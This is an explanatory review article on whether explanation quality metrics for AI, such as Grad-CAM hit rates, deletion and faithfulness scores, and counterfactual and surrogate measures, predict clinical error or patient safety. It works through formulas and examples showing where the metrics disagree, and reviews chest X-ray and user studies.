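# Do explanation quality metrics for AI predict clinical error, incident response time or patient safety?

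## What explanation scores are and which outcomes they are meant to track

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that studies how to account for the outputs of AI systems. The need is clear with deep neural networks, which compute their outputs through millions of learned parameters that nobody can read as a line of reasoning. In this field, an explanation is anything shown to a user to account for an output, such as a heatmap laid over an image, a list of influential features, a set of similar past cases, a description of what would have changed the result, or written reasoning.

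Safety was part of the early argument for AI explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) pointed out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that nobody can test a complex system completely, because nobody can list every scenario in which it might fail. If the system can explain its output, a person can at least check whether the reasoning is sound. That only works if the explanation is good, and researchers have invented many ways of grading explanations. An explanation quality metric is a rule for giving an explanation a number, called its score, that represents how good it is.

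Whether a high explanation score indicates that a system will be safer to use is an empirical question. Scores are an attractive substitute for direct measures of safety because they are easier to obtain. Diagnostic errors, the time staff take to respond to an alarm, and harm to patients are all slow and expensive to observe.

### A chest X-ray classifier and its heatmap

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a neural network called DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. For each X-ray, the network outputs a probability for each of 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, and the system flags a finding when its probability passes a threshold. A doctor would have good reason to doubt these flags, since 64% were wrong on X-rays from the NIH,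 47% on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and 57% on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi. The NIH figure is probably somewhat too high, because the labels there came from written radiology reports and missed some real findings.

The heatmap comes from Grad-CAM, an attribution method, which assigns each input feature or pixel a share of the responsibility for a model's output. By its final layers, the network has reduced the X-ray to a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell holds 1,024 numbers, one for each pattern the network has learned to detect. Grad-CAM weights each pattern by how strongly the network's output for the finding responds to it, adds up the weighted patterns in each cell, and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a coarse map of the evidence for the finding. Software then stretches the map to the size of the X-ray and lays it on top, as in *CheXpert* (2019), the paper that introduced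 the Stanford collection.

Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes the intended use of heat maps. A physician uses the map to check whether the areas that influenced the model are ones a physician would look at or irrelevant spots.

Chapagai and colleagues graded these heatmaps with a localization metric, which scores how well a heatmap overlaps a region that people have marked as relevant. Their metric counts a hit when the hottest point falls inside the area that radiologists outlined. The heatmaps had a hit rate of 0.575 on 520 findings from Stanford, compared with 0.888 for radiologists who marked the most representative point themselves. An earlier comparison, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), also found that Grad-CAM did worse than a human benchmark, with the widest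 gap on small findings and findings with complex shapes. Chapagai and colleagues also computed a score they call anatomical enrichment, which is roughly the share of the heatmap that lies on the chest, corrected for how much of the image the chest takes up.

The hit rate and the enrichment score are automatic metrics, meaning a computer calculates them without asking or observing users. Radiologists drew the outlines used for the hit rate, but nobody had to look at a heatmap and make a decision.

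A downstream outcome is a result that the explanation should improve when someone uses it. For the doctor with the X-ray, this means accepting fewer false flags, dismissing fewer real findings and perhaps reading faster. Ultimately, it means fewer patients harmed by a wrong or late diagnosis. A hit rate of 0.575 describes pixels, and it is not obvious what it implies about any of these outcomes.

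### Other kinds of explanation

Heatmaps are only one kind of explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, distinguishes five types.

Feature attributions score each input feature by its relevance to the output. The scores for an image form a heatmap, while those for a patient record would form a ranked list of entries such as age or blood pressure. Concept explanations use properties that a person can recognise and name, which researchers extract from the model's inner layers. Example explanations use other cases, either typical members of a class or counterfactuals, which are versions of the input with the smallest changes that would have altered the output. White-box surrogates are simple models, such as decision trees or rule sets, that imitate the opaque model closely enough for a person to read them in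 its place. Natural language explanations are written justifications, which the model may produce with its answer or a separate language model may produce afterwards.

The types overlap. LIME, a popular method, fits a small surrogate model around a single case and reads feature attributions off it.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations of explanations by who takes part and what they do.

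Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task. In their medical example, the best way to test a system meant to help doctors diagnose a disease is to have doctors make diagnoses with it. A good explanation then produces results such as better identification of errors. They also proposed a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help other people do the same task.

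Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on simplified tasks, so laypeople can often replace scarce experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or use an input and its explanation to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. They might also say what change to the input would produce a different output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal definition of quality as a proxy, such as the number of features in the explanation or the overlap between a heatmap and an outline. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or proxy in question, but they also allowed it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. The first open problem on their list was which proxies suit which real-world applications.

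Most explanation metrics are functionally grounded. Dembinsky and colleagues, who counted only metrics of this kind, reviewed 1,459 papers and kept 362 sources that proposed a metric or a variant of one. These sources contained over 400 metrics, many nearly identical, which the researchers sorted into 41 groups. Earlier reviews had reported between 10 and 90 metrics.

Of the 41 groups, 25 apply to feature attributions, but the review found direct support in the literature for applying only 2 to natural language explanations. The largest share, 18 groups, directly measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used (many papers call this fidelity). Another 12 measure plausibility, which is how well the explanation fits what people expect to see.

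An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. Suppose the heatmap for a collapsed lung highlights the patient's shoulder. The network may have relied on the shoulder, in which case the heatmap is accurate and the flaw is in the model, or it may have relied on the lung, in which case the heatmap is misleading. The doctor cannot tell which by looking, and a localization metric gives a low score either way.

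Few of these metrics have a threshold above which an explanation counts as good. Dembinsky and colleagues also state that automatic scores cannot replace human-centred assessment of whether an explanation helps in practice.

*Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026), a recent paper on tabular health data, is typical of work at this level. It applied six metrics to five explanation methods on four public datasets, which covered Caesarean sections, diabetic eye disease, breast cancer and early diabetes. SHAP, a method that uses an idea from game theory to divide the model's output among the input features, received a fidelity score of 1.000 on every dataset, while LIME ranged from 0.791 to 0.890. SHAP's perfect score was guaranteed because, as Qureshi and colleagues stress, its values add up exactly to the output of the study's tree-based model by construction. On the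 breast cancer data, SHAP's explanations contained about 14 features each, even at the strictest cut-off for importance. Fidelity does not measure whether a clinician can do anything useful with that many features.

Qureshi and colleagues justify their simplicity metric, which counts features, by saying that short explanations support trust and rapid decisions in high-stakes settings. That is a claim about response time, but they did not time anyone, and they list clinician accuracy, completion time and error rate as future work. They are open about this and present the paper as a comparison of methods, not a clinical validation. Still, a hurried reader could easily conclude that the best-scoring method is the safest one to give a doctor.

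### From the score to the patient

Several steps separate a score from an outcome. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes part of this chain, from the explanation through the user's understanding and decision process to the practical task. The chain below, for the X-ray case, adds the score at the start and the consequences at the end.

1. Score: a computer grades the heatmap, say by its hit rate.
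2. What the explanation conveys: the heatmap carries some information about the model, which may or may not include anything about whether this flag is correct.
3. What the user understands: the doctor looks at the coloured patch and takes it to mean something.
4. Reliance: the doctor accepts or rejects the flag. Accepting a wrong flag is overreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.
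5. Decision: the doctor records a diagnosis. The share of cases that doctors decide correctly with the AI's advice is the human-AI team accuracy.
6. Outcome: the patient receives the right treatment in time, or does not.

The link between explanation scores and clinical outcomes can fail before any doctor is involved. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether their enrichment score separates correct flags from false ones, as it should if false flags tend to come with misplaced heatmaps. On the Hanoi X-rays, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were false. Keeping only the half with the highest enrichment reduced this to 50.3%. Keeping the half with the highest network confidence, which requires no heatmap, reduced it to 42.1%. On the NIH X-rays, selecting by enrichment slightly increased the share of false flags, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

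The likely reason is that a confident false positive arises when the network finds strong evidence for a disease that is not there, and this evidence usually lies in the chest, where evidence for a real disease would also lie. So a doctor who checks the heatmap will often find it in a sensible place even though the flag is wrong. This seriously weakens the most intuitive explanation of how heatmaps prevent errors. But Chapagai and colleagues tested only one summary of where the heat falls, the enrichment score, and ran no study with readers, so radiologists may be able to extract information from the maps that the score misses.

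What a user understands from an explanation depends on the person as well as the method. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues, 2026), a review of explanation methods in medical imaging, uses "explainability" for what the method produces and "interpretation" for what the clinician makes of it. A saliency map is an example of explainability, and a clinician's reading of the map as a sign of a tumour is an example of interpretation. Interpretation varies with expertise and context. One doctor may take a red patch on the map to mean "the disease is here", while a colleague may correctly take it to mean "the computer used this area". No automatic metric detects this difference in understanding.

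After that, the explanation's effect depends on other conditions in the clinic. A doctor may understand the heatmap perfectly and still accept the flag because the queue is long. Even if the doctor corrects a diagnosis, the correction may come too late to matter, or it may concern a finding that would never have harmed the patient.

Chen and colleagues concluded that a good faithfulness score is not conclusive evidence that an explanation is useful until someone has established a direct link between that score and the task. Once the link is established, researchers can use the score to screen out poor explanations before running a more expensive user study. However, researchers have often used scores before establishing that link.

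### Whether to explain, and how well

Experiments with users can test whether showing an explanation helps more than showing none (the presence question) and whether a higher-scoring explanation helps more than a lower-scoring one (the quality question). People often confuse the two.

To answer the presence question for the X-ray system, a hospital could give some doctors the flags alone and others the flags with heatmaps, then compare their errors. This would help the hospital decide whether to switch the heatmaps on. But if all the heatmaps come from one method and nobody compares the higher-scoring ones with the lower-scoring ones, the experiment can't show whether a better score leads to fewer errors. Doctors with heatmaps might do better because the overlay makes them look at the image for longer, or because they trust the system more. Dembinsky and colleagues, drawing on earlier research,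 note that people tend to trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully. Such an effect could be just as large for a bad heatmap as for a good one. If the heatmaps didn't reduce errors, that wouldn't show that the metric is useless either, since perhaps none of them scored well enough to help.

Testing whether explanation quality matters requires a different design, in which every doctor sees the same flags with a heatmap but the heatmaps differ in score. Researchers then check whether errors fall as scores rise. Only this comparison directly tests predictive validity, which is how well a score predicts a later, separately measured outcome.

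Whether heatmaps help doctors is a separate question from whether a heatmap's score predicts how much it helps. Heatmaps might help on average even though high-scoring ones help no more than mediocre ones, which would make the score useless. Or heatmaps might do harm on average, with high-scoring ones doing less harm than the rest. The score would then have predictive validity, but the hospital should still turn the heatmaps off.

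Chen and colleagues advised researchers who run a user study to check whether the proxy scores they computed beforehand correlated with success on the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim had imagined a table with a row for every real-world task and a column for every explanation method, where each cell records how well users performed. One cell might record how much a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Anyone could then compare a metric's scores with the results in the table. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that the table would be expensive to build because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

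## How the scores are computed and why metrics disagree

In the formulas below, the input $x$ has $d$ features, such as pixels or entries in a patient record. The model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of a collapsed lung, is $s(x)$. An attribution method gives feature $i$ the importance $\phi_i$.

### Faithfulness: remove a feature and see what happens

If a feature matters to the model, removing it should change the output. The deletion metric, called pixel flipping when the features are pixels, is a procedure based on this idea.

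1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with a supposedly neutral value, called the baseline, such as black for a pixel.
3. Run the model again and record its score.
4. Continue down the ranking until no original features remain.

If $x^{(k)}$ is the input with its top $k$ features replaced, the area under the resulting curve is roughly the average score along the way:

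$$\text{Deletion AUC} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} s\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

A lower area is better because it means the model's score fell as soon as the features ranked as important were removed. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, point out that this procedure treats features as independent, which is strictly correct only for models that add up separate contributions. Suppose an X-ray shows a disease in two places and either is enough for the network to detect it. A correct heatmap highlights both, but deleting one barely lowers the model's score, so the heatmap gets a poor grade. Deletion also ignores the size of the attributions and uses only their order.

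Faithfulness correlation does use the sizes. A program picks many random groups of features, replaces each group $S$ with baseline values, and checks whether the groups with the larger total attribution also produce the larger drops:

$$\text{FC} = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\;\; s(x)-s(x_{S\to\text{baseline}})\Big)$$

The best value is 1. The formula assumes that the effect of removing a group of features is the sum of the effects of removing each one, which is false when features interact. Doubling every attribution leaves the correlation the same, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the attributions are the right size.

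### The same explanation under two baselines

Both metrics need a replacement value, and the choice of value can determine the result. For example, the risk score $f = 2a + b$ is 5 for a patient with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$. Across all patients, $a$ averages 0 and $b$ averages 2.5.

| Replacement value | Drop when $a$ goes | Drop when $b$ goes | More important feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 3 | $b$ |
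| Average | 2 | 0.5 | $a$ |

For the same model and patient, an explanation that ranks $b$ first is faithful when values are replaced with zeros and unfaithful when they are replaced with averages. Both calculations are correct. Replacing $b$ with zero measures how much it adds to the total, while replacing it with its average measures how much it sets this patient apart from others. A doctor could reasonably want either, but somebody has to choose one before computing the score.

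The choice is harder for images because there is no obvious way to make a region empty. Air looks black on a chest X-ray, so a black patch over the lung is itself evidence. Researchers have tried average colours, random noise, blurring and software that fills the gap with plausible content. Wang and Wang conclude that there is no theoretical justification for calling any of these truly uninformative. The order in which the program removes features also affects faithfulness scores, according to research collected in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025).

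### Localization: compare the heatmap with a human outline

The pointing game is the hit rate that Chapagai and colleagues used for their chest X-rays. Over $N$ images, where people have outlined the area $B_n$ in image $n$,

$$\text{Hit rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_i \phi_i(x_n)\in B_n\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and nothing in the heatmap counts except its hottest pixel. Intersection over union takes in more of the heatmap. A program keeps the pixels above some threshold, calls that region $H$, and computes

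$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H\cap B|}{|H\cup B|}$$

A heatmap that covers 20 pixels, all inside a 100-pixel outline, counts as a hit in the pointing game but has an intersection over union of only 0.2. Lowering the threshold enlarges the heatmap region $H$ and can raise or lower this score, so studies need to report the threshold with it.

Neither formula includes the model, so both rely on the assumption that it uses the parts of the image people would use, which was the problem with the shoulder heatmap earlier. Wang and Wang built an extreme case with a linear model that recognises handwritten digits. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, so each pixel's exact contribution is known. They raised the weight of the top-left pixel by the same amount for all ten digits. Every digit's total rose equally, so the classifications stayed the same and accuracy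 remained at 79.51%. The hit rate fell from 100% to 0% because the largest contribution now came from an empty corner.

A pixel that helps all ten digits equally has no influence on which digit wins, so a good explanation of the choice should arguably leave it out. The hit rate does not distinguish between explaining the choice among digits and explaining one digit's total. The opposite error is also easy to produce, because a filter that only traces the edges of objects can do well in the pointing game without using the model.

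### Stability and complexity

Stability metrics grade an explanation by how little it moves when the input changes slightly. Maximum sensitivity takes the worst case within a small distance $r$ of the original:

$$\text{Max-Sensitivity} = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\;\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|$$

Average sensitivity uses the mean instead of the maximum. Programs can't try every nearby input, so they test a sample. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) used 20 altered copies of each record. The maximum and average can differ widely. In one group of their results, Feature Ablation, which removes features one at a time and records the change in output, had a maximum sensitivity of 72.6 but a modest average sensitivity.

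The assumption is that the model behaves the same way on the original and altered inputs. If its behaviour changes, a faithful explanation should change too, but that change will worsen the explanation's score. A method that gave every patient the same explanation would score zero, the best possible result.

Complexity metrics reward explanations that concentrate on a few features. The usual version converts each attribution into a share $p_i = |\phi_i| / \sum_j |\phi_j|$ and computes the entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread:

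$$\text{Complexity} = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i$$

Complexity is 0 when one feature has all the importance, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when two features share it equally, and at its maximum, $\ln d$, when $d$ features share it equally. Lower scores are considered better on the assumption that people find short explanations easier to use. The score doesn't measure whether an explanation is correct, so one that puts all the importance on a single wrong feature gets the best possible score. Comparing scores between datasets is also risky because the maximum grows with the number of features. In the datasets of Pereira and colleagues, the maximum ranges from 1.39 for 4 features to 7.48 for 1,776, and they found a correlation of 0.71 between complexity and the number of features.

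### Counterfactuals: small changes and few changes

A counterfactual first has to change the model's prediction. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, a review, call this validity and measure it as the fraction of generated counterfactuals that succeed. They then give formulas for how much a set of $k$ counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_k$ demands of the user. For numerical features,

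$$\text{Proximity} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(c_i,x)$$

$$\text{Sparsity} = 1-\frac{1}{k\,d}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{l=1}^{d}\mathbf{1}\big[c_i^{\,l}\neq x^{l}\big]$$

Proximity is higher when the total change is small, and sparsity is higher when fewer features change, so the two metrics can rank counterfactuals differently. For example, a model with four features might predict high blood sugar after dinner. One counterfactual cuts carbohydrates by two standard deviations and changes nothing else. Another changes carbohydrates, walking time and the hour of the meal by 0.3 standard deviations each. If proximity is the negative sum of these changes, the first counterfactual scores better on sparsity (0.75 against 0.25) but worse on proximity ($-2$ against $-0.9$).

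Once the units are settled, both formulas treat all changes as equally possible, so a counterfactual that makes the patient two years younger could score well on both. They also don't measure any effects beyond the model's output. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, warn that a counterfactual may recommend changing a symptom, which improves the prediction without removing the disease that caused it.

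### Metrics that reverse each other's rankings

Two metrics with the same stated target can prefer different explanations. The risk score $f = 2a + b$ is enough to show it. One explanation reports the weights, $(2, 1)$, and another reports the contributions for this patient, $(2, 3)$. Deletion with zeros favours the contributions, since removing $b$ first takes the output from 5 to 2, while removing $a$ first only takes it to 3. Now consider infidelity, a metric that applies random changes $I$ to the input and compares the predicted change in output with the real one:

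$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower scores are better. The weights predict every change exactly, so they score a perfect 0. The contributions are wrong by $2I_b$ whenever $b$ changes, where $I_b$ is the change in $b$, so the ranking flips. Wang and Wang's diagnosis fits this case well, because weights describe how sensitive the output is to a change while contributions describe what adds up to the output, and a metric built for one is poorly suited to evaluating the other.

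Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to a selected set of features $R$, such as the words in a radiology report that supposedly led to a diagnosis:

$$\text{Sufficiency} = s(x)-s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{Comprehensiveness} = s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

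Here $x^{R}$ keeps only the selected words and $x^{\setminus R}$ deletes them. Lower sufficiency is better because it means the selected words alone come closer to preserving the prediction, while higher comprehensiveness is better because it means deleting them lowers the predicted probability more. Suppose a model's probability is 0.9, of which 0.6 comes from the presence of either "opacity" or "consolidation" and 0.3 from "fever". Selecting "opacity" gives a sufficiency of 0.3 and a comprehensiveness of 0, because "consolidation" still contributes the 0.6 when "opacity" is deleted. Selecting "fever" gives 0.6 and 0.3, so "opacity" scores better on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness.

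Shanklin and colleagues trace disagreements like this to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Requiring an explanation to reflect the model accurately doesn't settle any of these choices. They think the explanation's purpose has to settle them, and they try this out on the notices that American lenders must send to people they turn down for credit. In that setting, they found support for only some of the choices in one bank's procedure.

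*DeepFaith* (2025) puts ten faithfulness metrics into a single theoretical framework and derives from it one objective for training a method to produce explanations. This is useful for engineering, but the shared framework doesn't remove the reversals above, and an explanation that does fairly well on all ten metrics may still be wrong for a particular user's question.

### How often they disagree in practice

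Metrics often disagree in experiments, though not always. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), which introduced the MetaQuantus tool, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues trained a network to recognise digits pasted onto photographs. They compared three attribution methods, and the simplest, which uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, ranked first or last depending on the faithfulness metric. The M4 benchmark, also from 2023, was meant to make comparisons more consistent by running attribution methods through a common set of faithfulness metrics across different models and kinds of data. Seth and Sankarapu object that it covers faithfulness but not robustness, so a method's rank in M4 doesn't show whether its explanations are stable.

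Pereira and colleagues ran three methods on 32 tabular datasets. The table gives their average results for models with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 90 to 95%, on records that every model classified correctly.

| Method | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.129 | 0.538 | 0.181 |
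| Kernel SHAP | 0.283 | 0.571 | 1.362 |
| Feature Ablation | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.641 |

LIME is the most stable method but has the lowest faithfulness estimate. On selectivity, another faithfulness metric that applies deletion to table columns, LIME ranks slightly ahead of Kernel SHAP, and the three methods hardly differ. Feature Ablation's lead on the faithfulness estimate is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it would otherwise be, because the metric works much like the method, which replaces a feature and measures the change in output. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge this similarity.

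An older benchmark, *OpenXAI* (2022), placed LIME among the most faithful methods and found Integrated Gradients to be the most stable. The datasets, models and settings differed, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but it does mean that readers can't assume a finding that LIME is faithful in one study will hold in another.

*DocXEval* (2026) tested explanations for models that process documents. Five faithfulness metrics produced strongly correlated rankings, but two others correlated with none of the rest. Agreement may be weak evidence of accuracy when metrics share a procedure, because they would also share its errors. Agreement looks worse for written explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail faithfulness metrics to answers on a set of commonsense questions. Averaged over four language models, the results conflicted in about 48%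 of cases, close to the 50% expected if each verdict were a coin flip.

Pereira and colleagues also compared records that all their models got right with records that all of them got wrong, and neither selectivity nor the faithfulness estimate reliably indicated which predictions were wrong. Selectivity was nearly the same in both groups. The faithfulness estimate tended to be lower for the wrong predictions, especially with LIME, but among the most accurate models LIME's estimate was higher for the wrong predictions (0.502) than for the right ones (0.254).

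### Checks on the explanations, and on the metrics

A metric should at least rank a real explanation above random noise. Wang and Wang tested this with pixel flipping, which rates an explanation as better if deleting its top-ranked pixels lowers the classifier's score faster. On VGG-16, an image classifier, deleting random pixels initially lowered the score faster than deleting the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, so the metric rated random noise as the better explanation.

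This happens because random deletion scatters isolated dots over the picture and makes it unlike anything in the training data, while Grad-CAM's pixels form a solid patch. The methods that did best also picked scattered pixels. Wang and Wang then deleted random pixels from within the area that Grad-CAM marked as important, and the score fell faster than with either Grad-CAM's order or fully random deletion. So pixel flipping picks up some information about which area matters, but it also measures the damage from an unnatural image.

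Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018 called remove and retrain, or ROAR. It deletes the top-ranked pixels from the images and trains a new model on what is left, so that the model is tested on the kind of images it was trained on. If the new model's accuracy drops sharply, the deleted pixels carried information needed for the task. ROAR takes a lot of computation because each level of deletion requires training another model. It is also a somewhat indirect test of the explanation, because the new model may solve the task differently from the model being explained.

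Parameter randomisation, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced the same year, tests the explanation more directly. It replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones and generates the heatmap again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be a good account of what the network learned. The test drew attention to heatmaps that resemble the output of an edge detector. These look sensible on almost any picture because objects have edges. Later work found that the test's results also depend on how researchers normalise the heatmaps, what order they randomise the layers in, and how they measure similarity.

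Hedström and colleagues argue that this difficulty has no complete solution. Checking whether a metric measures faithfulness would require explanations already known to be faithful, and these usually don't exist for neural networks. Researchers can still check whether a metric is reliable. MetaQuantus tests whether a metric's results stay steady under minor noise in the input or the model, and whether they change when the disturbance is large enough to disrupt the prediction. Failing either test is a good reason to distrust a metric, but a metric that passes both may still measure something other than faithfulness.

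### A close imitation can lose the network's advantage

White-box surrogates have a fidelity score of their own, which is how closely the simple model reproduces the outputs of the complex one. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, calculates it for a network $f$ and its best linear imitation $g$ as

$$\lambda(f) = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))}$$

This is an $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate reached 0.92, which most people would call faithful. Eshbaugh then compared the models' predictions with the actual costs. The network had an $R^2$ of 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the data had 0.78, and the surrogate had 0.67.

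The last figure is a little puzzling. If a network has learned the data well, the best linear fit to its outputs should be close to the best linear fit to the data, so a surrogate this far below the plain linear model suggests systematic errors in the network or something odd in the fitting. The other numbers support a safer conclusion. A linear surrogate can hardly beat 0.78 on these data, so however closely it matches the network's outputs, it must lose most of the network's advantage, which lies in the small part it fails to match.

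In his second experiment, Eshbaugh tested a change of population by training a network on California house prices in the middle 80% of the income range and also evaluating it on the top 10%. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both ranges, even though it predicted prices much worse than the network in the middle range and better than the network in the top range. Both experiments used single networks on standard datasets, and the surrogates were linear and global, so the size of the effect could be quite different for a method like LIME, which imitates the model around one case.

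### The case for known ground truth

Haufe and colleagues think the problem starts earlier, with explanation methods defined without specifying which question they answer. Their main example is the suppressor, a feature that has no statistical relation to the target but helps the model remove noise from a feature that is related to it. Suppose a measurement is $X_1 = Y - X_2$, where $Y$ is the target and $X_2$ is unrelated to it. The best model is $X_1 + X_2$, which recovers $Y$ exactly. It gives both features a weight of 1, even though $X_2$ alone is useless for predicting $Y$.

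In a clinic, $X_2$ might be age. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure and not to age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the reading. SHAP, LIME and several other popular methods can then assign importance to age, and a doctor may conclude that older patients are at greater risk. Faithfulness metrics, including ROAR, won't detect the mistake, because deleting age makes the predictions worse, so an explanation that highlights it looks faithful.

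The explanation is accurate in the narrow sense that the model does use age in its calculation, and a defender of these methods could say that the doctor has read too much into it. Haufe and colleagues answer that people want explanations for purposes such as checking a diagnosis against medical knowledge or finding possible causes of disease, which require more than an accurate list of inputs. They propose a minimum condition, called the statistical association property, that a feature should receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the target. Meeting this condition is not sufficient for those purposes, since an association need not be a cause.

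Their wider proposal reverses the usual order. Researchers would start with what a user needs to know, state it as a formal problem, design a method to solve it, and analyse that method mathematically. They would then test the method on data built so that the correct explanation is known. One such benchmark adds artificial lesions to real brain scans, so researchers know which pixels carry the information. They would refine stability and similar qualities only after the method had given correct answers.

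I think the argument is a strong criticism of current metrics but a less complete replacement for them. Known ground truth can expose a bad method, but artificial data can't cover everything that happens in a hospital, as Haufe and colleagues accept. Mathematics also can't confirm that the formal problem matches what the doctor wanted to know. Hedström and colleagues add that knowing which features the designers made informative is different from knowing which ones the network used. For example, a network might detect an artificial lesion from a faint seam around it, and a heatmap that correctly showed the seam could be marked wrong. *OpenXAI* avoids that problem by testing methods on logistic regression, where the model's weights are known, but such a model hardly needs explaining.

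### Evaluation cards

A more modest proposal is to make authors write down what their metric does. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) reviewed eleven surveys and found recurring gaps. Papers introduced metrics without naming the property they measure, left out the conditions under which the results hold, seldom tested the metric's sensitivity, rarely discussed disagreement with other metrics, and often supplied no code.

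Their card is a one-page form to accompany each new metric. It records the target property, whether the evaluation involves users, the kinds of model and data, and every assumption. It also lists the evidence for the metric, known failures, ways a method could score well without improving, and which metric should take priority if two conflict. In the completed example, for deletion, they recommend giving it priority over its counterpart, insertion, when the aim is to identify features the model needs, as in a safety audit.

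The example also confuses the direction of the deletion score. It describes unnatural images as a way to get a high score, but a rapid collapse in the model's confidence produces a low area under the curve, which is the good result. The form has no field for whether a higher or lower score is better, and adding one would be an easy improvement.

A larger omission is that the form has no field for how well a metric correlates with people's performance when they use the explanations, although it has fields for sensitivity and stability analyses and for correlations with related metrics. An author could complete every field for a metric that has never been tested with users, though the field on user involvement would show this.

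## Do higher scores go with better human performance?

Only a handful of studies report results that could fill the field missing from the evaluation card, and they measured people in different ways. Some recorded whether people made correct decisions with an explanation, or whether they learned to predict the model's output. Others only asked people how good they found the explanation or how much they trusted it. These ratings are the easiest results to collect but the least direct evidence about safety, because people can like an explanation that misleads them.

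The usual summary is a correlation coefficient, $r$, between the score and human performance. It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in human performance that a straight-line relation with the score accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9%.

### Heatmap placement and correct decisions

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested decisions most directly. They showed 320 lay users photographs, each with the label that a neural network, ResNet-34, had given it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. About half the users judged photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 mostly familiar categories, and the rest judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. Each user saw one kind of explanation throughout, or none. Two kinds were heatmaps computed from the network,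 one by Grad-CAM and one by Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the network's score for the label highest.

For the correlations, Nguyen and colleagues took 150 photographs per dataset that the network had labelled correctly. They scored each heatmap against a box that people had drawn around the object, using the pointing game, intersection over union, and a pass-or-fail version of intersection over union. They then correlated each photograph's score with the accuracy of the users who had judged it.

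For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation ($r$) with user accuracy was 0.22 for intersection over union, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for the pass-or-fail version. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, all correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. So the best localization metric accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between photographs. Users often judged the label correctly even when the heatmap barely overlapped the object, because they could also see the photograph.

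It makes sense to restrict the correlations to correct labels, because the boxes mark the true object and a wrong label has no box of its own. But when every label is correct, the right answer is always to accept, so a user's accuracy is the rate at which that user accepts. A heatmap that persuaded people to accept everything would produce perfect accuracy. These correlations therefore can't show whether well-placed heatmaps help people catch errors, which is the help the doctor facing many false flags needs.

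Even the small positive correlation for Grad-CAM may not mean that better heatmaps helped users. A large object in plain view is easy to recognise, and a heatmap can easily overlap the box around it. Users would be accurate on photographs like this, and the heatmaps would score highly, even if nobody looked at the heatmaps. Comparing a good and a bad heatmap for the same photograph would remove this problem, but these correlations compare different photographs.

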